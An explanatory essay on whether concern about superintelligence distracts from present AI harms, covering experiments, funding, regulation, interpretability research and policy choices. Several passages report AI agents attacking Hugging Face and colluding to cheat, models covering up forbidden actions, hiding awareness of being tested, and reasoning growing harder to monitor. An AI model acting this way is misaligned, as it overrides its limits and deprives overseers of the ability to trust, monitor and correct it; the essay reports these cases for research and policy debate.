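Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all in the United States except 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style the same, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the manner of the New York Times.

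The items about existential risk did what one would expect. On a five-point scale, they raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction charge were right about public concern, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. These are the changes compared with the control group:

| What people rated about immediate harms | First test | Repeat in Study 3 |
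|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 in Study 1 | +0.12 |
| How likely they are within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 in Study 2 | +0.07 |
| How much they would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42 in Study 2 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, three or four of the 69 tests would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance, so the researchers corrected for this. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 remained clearly significant. The fall of 0.42, the one result that supports the critics, came very close, but it did not appear again in the larger Study 3. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

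These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fearing an apocalypse leaves them less worried about other problems. They are much weaker evidence about governments and charities, which have limited budgets and can't spend the same money on two problems. The experiments also measured the effect of only five short news items, so they can't show how years of such coverage would affect people, or how it would affect those who set budgets.

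Lex Fridman's podcast gives a rough idea of how much attention superintelligence gets among people close to the industry. Koçak and colleagues extracted 1,943 conclusions from its interviews. Existential risk was among the most common topics, with 209 conclusions (about 11%), compared with 120 about jobs and 98 about human relationships. Superintelligence gets a lot of attention there, but so do other topics. The guests on one technology podcast are hardly typical, though.

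### Has money or law moved?

Law has clearly shifted toward extreme risks from AI. O'Sullivan cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its strictest duties on developers of very large models. (President Trump revoked it in January 2025.) Britain set up a taskforce on frontier AI, now part of its AI Security Institute, to study extreme risks. Bareis and colleagues add that in 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning to the European Parliament that AI could cause human extinction.

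To show that the focus on superintelligence displaced other regulation, a critic would have to find a rule on present harms that lawmakers would otherwise have passed. O'Sullivan says that workers still depend on inadequate old laws for protection from surveillance by software. That may well be true, but employers who like the software have their own reasons to oppose new laws. O'Sullivan also accepts that the EU's AI Act tries to regulate present harms, and the same law has rules for the most powerful models.

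The evidence about money is thinner. O'Sullivan says that donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation, have shaped what researchers study by putting significant funds into AI safety. But O'Sullivan gives no figures for what other research has lost. Hart gives one case on the other side, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, and presents it as a gain for work on contemporary AI. The centre started with $13 million, largely thanks to CSER, the neighbouring existential-risk centre. One grant can't show what usually happens, but worry about the far future can bring in money for work on contemporary AI.

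A falling share of funding for work on AI's present harms would not show that the focus on superintelligence had diverted money from it either. Suppose that funders spend £20 million a year on present harms and nothing on superintelligence. Five years later they spend £25 million on present harms and £30 million on superintelligence. The share for present harms has dropped from 100% to 45%, although researchers in that field have £5 million more. They have lost money to superintelligence only if they would otherwise have received more than £25 million. Some donors give to prevent human extinction and would never have paid for an audit of hiring software. The supply of skilled researchers is harder to increase than funding. If young computer scientists follow the prestige into one field, as O'Sullivan believes, the other field loses them.

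The answer also depends on whether one counts the money spent on *building* advanced AI. O'Sullivan notes that Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI, a thousand times the Cambridge centre's grant. *How AI Fails Us* (2021), by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, objects to this larger flow of money. It argues that the ambition to build autonomous systems that outperform people concentrates power and resources in an engineering elite, at the expense of tools that help people work together. This spending seems a better target for criticism than safety research, because if the pursuit of superintelligence is diverting resources from more useful kinds of AI, most of the diversion is in companies' investment budgets.

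Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, selected from a search of two large academic databases in September 2024, to see which subjects the research neglected. Few of the papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies, and many relied on speculative growth models or attributed human qualities to machines. This is a useful criticism of those papers, but because the search selected papers about existential risk, it can't show how much other researchers were writing about politics or corporate power.

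Narayanan and Kapoor say that safety researchers concentrate on the harm AI could do, and that people know strikingly little about how criminals and other attackers actually use it. The public record of AI incidents comes mostly from news reports, which leave out incidents that journalists miss or find uninteresting. Anyone could check this claim, and funders could fix the problem without settling any argument about superintelligence.

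Kapoor and Narayanan themselves attribute the neglect of resilience mostly to causes other than the focus on superintelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they observe that resilience needs many agencies, companies and local bodies to act together, which the American federal government is bad at organizing. Restricting a few AI companies takes one order from the president, and it feels satisfying because the companies created the risk. On this account, the focus on superintelligence may give politicians an excuse to neglect resilience, but hospitals would probably have poor computer security even if nobody had ever heard of superintelligence.

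### Would other priorities make people safer?

Whether the focus on superintelligence leaves people worse off depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is, which experts disagree about. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust such numbers. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but there are no earlier superintelligences to count, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. If one expert puts the risk at 10% and another at 0.01%, a programme that would halve it is worth a thousand times as much to the first as to the second.

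The disagreement seems to be mainly about forecasts and causes rather than values. O'Sullivan suggests that people who worry about superintelligence let hypothetical future lives outweigh the suffering of people alive today. Some do reason this way, but the worry doesn't require it, since a catastrophe within twenty years would kill people who are already alive. When Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37% for jobs and 26% for relationships. Evidence could in principle resolve the disagreements about existential risk, though it may take a while. Koçak and colleagues describe an earlier project in which opposing experts barely moved towards each other after months of structured discussion.

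Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before more measurements resolved the doubt. The distinction is helpful, but it doesn't make speculative risks a low priority. Astronomers kept watching YR4 because they didn't know where it was going. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for AI too, and want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty.

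Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried than others partly because of how organisations adopt technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. This is a sensible answer to stories about a machine that takes orders too literally. It works less well for what happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody had adopted those agents, which were still in testing, the stage at which Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to catch bad behaviour safely.

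Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, drew the opposite lesson from the attack in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026). OpenAI had turned off safeguards and told the system to pursue advanced exploits, and Kaplan thought it had simply finished its task and reported the results. He argued that claims about runaway superintelligence distract from the real job of regulating how people use AI. But he wrote the day after the news broke, before investigators found that the agents had been helping each other to cheat. The cheating wasn't an attempt at world domination, but it casts doubt on his view that the system was only doing what it was told.

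The main argument for working on superintelligence early is that safety methods may take longer to develop than the systems that need them. If a method takes six years and the systems arrive in four, researchers who start today will be two years late, and those who wait for the systems to arrive will be six years late. Bostrom wanted people to start thinking about the problem before a breakthrough happened, though Hart points out that Bostrom's book didn't claim one was close. Dario Amodei of Anthropic similarly wants researchers to understand how AI models work inside before the models become overwhelmingly powerful.

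The same argument explains why good behaviour today doesn't reassure everyone. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, wrote that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but that he was still very worried about future ones. These views are consistent if the danger grows with capability. But the argument from timing alone would justify preparing for almost anything, so its supporters also need reasons to expect the danger and to think that work done now will still be useful when it comes.

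### Why an interpretability team changed its priorities

Researchers in *interpretability* try to work out what happens inside an AI model. For years, the main aim of Anthropic's team, one of the best known, was to break neural networks into understandable parts and describe how the parts produce behaviour. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

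Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Developers also rely on the reasoning that models write down before they answer, which is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

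These findings support one of the arguments for looking ahead. Reading a model's reasoning worked fairly well, cost little and needed no theory of how neural networks work, so a team that cared only about current models would naturally have chosen it. As late as July, Kaplan was telling readers they could eavesdrop on a chatbot by clicking on its "thinking" indicator. But the method gets less reliable as models improve, so a team with nothing else ready would be unprepared for later models.

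The tools that Anthropic is turning to came partly from its longer-term research. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one of them. While a model works, it represents information as long lists of numbers called activations. The tool consists of two copies of the model:

1. The first copy turns a list of activations into a written description.
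2. The second copy sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers.
3. Training rewards both copies when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry much of the information.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. Such findings help with auditing a current model, and they also bear on the most troubling part of the argument about superintelligence, that an AI might behave well only because it knows people are watching. However, the tool's training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

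Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends working on tasks with today's models that stand in for harder safety problems and have testable results. For example, a team could train a model to have a hidden bad goal and see whether its tools find it. This addresses a weakness of long-term research, where people can work for years on a theory about future systems without learning that it is wrong.

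Two leading teams have moved away from their most ambitious long-term research, which is evidence against the view that safety researchers are preoccupied with hypothetical machines. But the change does little to address the concerns of critics such as O'Sullivan. By "present-day" safety work, Lindsey means catching models that deceive people or attack computers. This doesn't help warehouse workers whose employers track them with software, or the people who look at violent images all day to train content filters.

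The distinction between present and future models is also becoming less clear. If the time horizons that METR measures keep doubling every 3.6 months, the models at the end of an 18-month project will handle tasks 32 times as long as those at the start. Even research meant to be useful in the medium term therefore has to work on models much more capable than the ones available when it begins.

### What each view would fund or require

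The views differ most clearly in what they would have governments and funders do. The table simplifies them, since people within each group disagree:

| Choice | People focused on superintelligence | People focused on present harms | Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit AI's capabilities or its access? | Many would limit capabilities | Limit particular uses, such as predictive policing | Keep AI widely available and protect what attackers would need or target |
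| A moratorium or step-by-step rules? | Many want a moratorium until safety is established | Rules for each use, with proof of safety before deployment | Ordinary rules, such as transparency and incident reporting |
| Research for future or present models? | Methods that would work on AI smarter than people | Bias, surveillance and working conditions | How people use and misuse AI, and whether it can do open-ended research |
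| Prevention or resilience? | Prevention, because there may be no second chance | More democratic control over AI | Resilience |

Some people who take superintelligence seriously would not cap what AI can do. Luuk, for instance, would limit its knowledge and permissions. Kaplan and O'Sullivan would both regulate uses, though they agree on little else. Regulating uses suits harms such as biased hiring, where the damage comes from a particular employer's decision. It doesn't fully cover loss of control, because the rules don't apply until somebody uses the system. The developer of the agents that attacked Hugging Face was still testing them, so a law aimed at customers would not have covered them.

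Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that governments should need stronger reasons for a restriction if it addresses undemonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A ban on superintelligence would address undemonstrated harm, but it would follow the normal process if a legislature passed it. Whether it would burden the right people depends on the danger. If a criminal uses a chatbot to plan an attack, the developer is only indirectly responsible. If an AI escapes, no criminal is involved, so a restriction on the developer falls on the right party.

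Step-by-step rules let lawmakers learn from mistakes, but they work badly if AI improves faster than lawmakers learn, so this choice depends heavily on how much AI research speeds up. O'Sullivan's proposals show that the camps disagree less than they seem to. They include citizens' assemblies and a say for workers in how software manages them, but also proof of safety before deployment and international limits on the most dangerous research. Many campaigners against superintelligence would readily support the last two.

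Much safety work applies to both present and future models. For example, a tool that detects when a model recognizes a test without showing it in its output is useful now and would be more useful later. The clearest conflict is over research that only one side values, such as mathematical theories of superintelligent agents or studies of how delivery apps treat drivers. Both sides should want to track how well AI handles long, messy projects, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to test. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading agents produced.

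**Prevention or resilience.** Kapoor and Narayanan think that trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands can't work for long. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best private ones. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather copy what worked in computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that are far better than people at finding certain software flaws, and defenders used them to fix their own systems before attackers could exploit the flaws. They admit, though, that early internet attacks did a lot of damage before defences improved.

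These approaches can help each other. If a private model learns to break into hospital computers in January and a free model can do it by June, restricting the private one gives hospitals five months to repair their systems. The restriction achieves little if they don't use that time. Repairs would also make it harder for an escaped AI to spread. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but allows that their policy conclusions may be right, since a more dangerous technology makes strong defences more urgent. Resilience helps least with a catastrophe that nobody survives or can reverse, which is the main concern of people focused on superintelligence.

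Preparing for superintelligence can conflict with preparing for AI as a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that releasing powerful models freely and encouraging competition between developers would spread power and strengthen defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Restricting AI to a few supervised companies could make a superintelligence easier to control, but would concentrate power and weaken defenders if AI is a normal technology. Critics who won't discuss very powerful AI have little influence over this choice. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argues that the political left has put itself in this position by mocking the technology and leaving the debate to the right.

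Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to promote open models cautiously for now and to be ready to change course. But this policy would be harder to reverse than most, including a licensing law or a moratorium, because a government can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.
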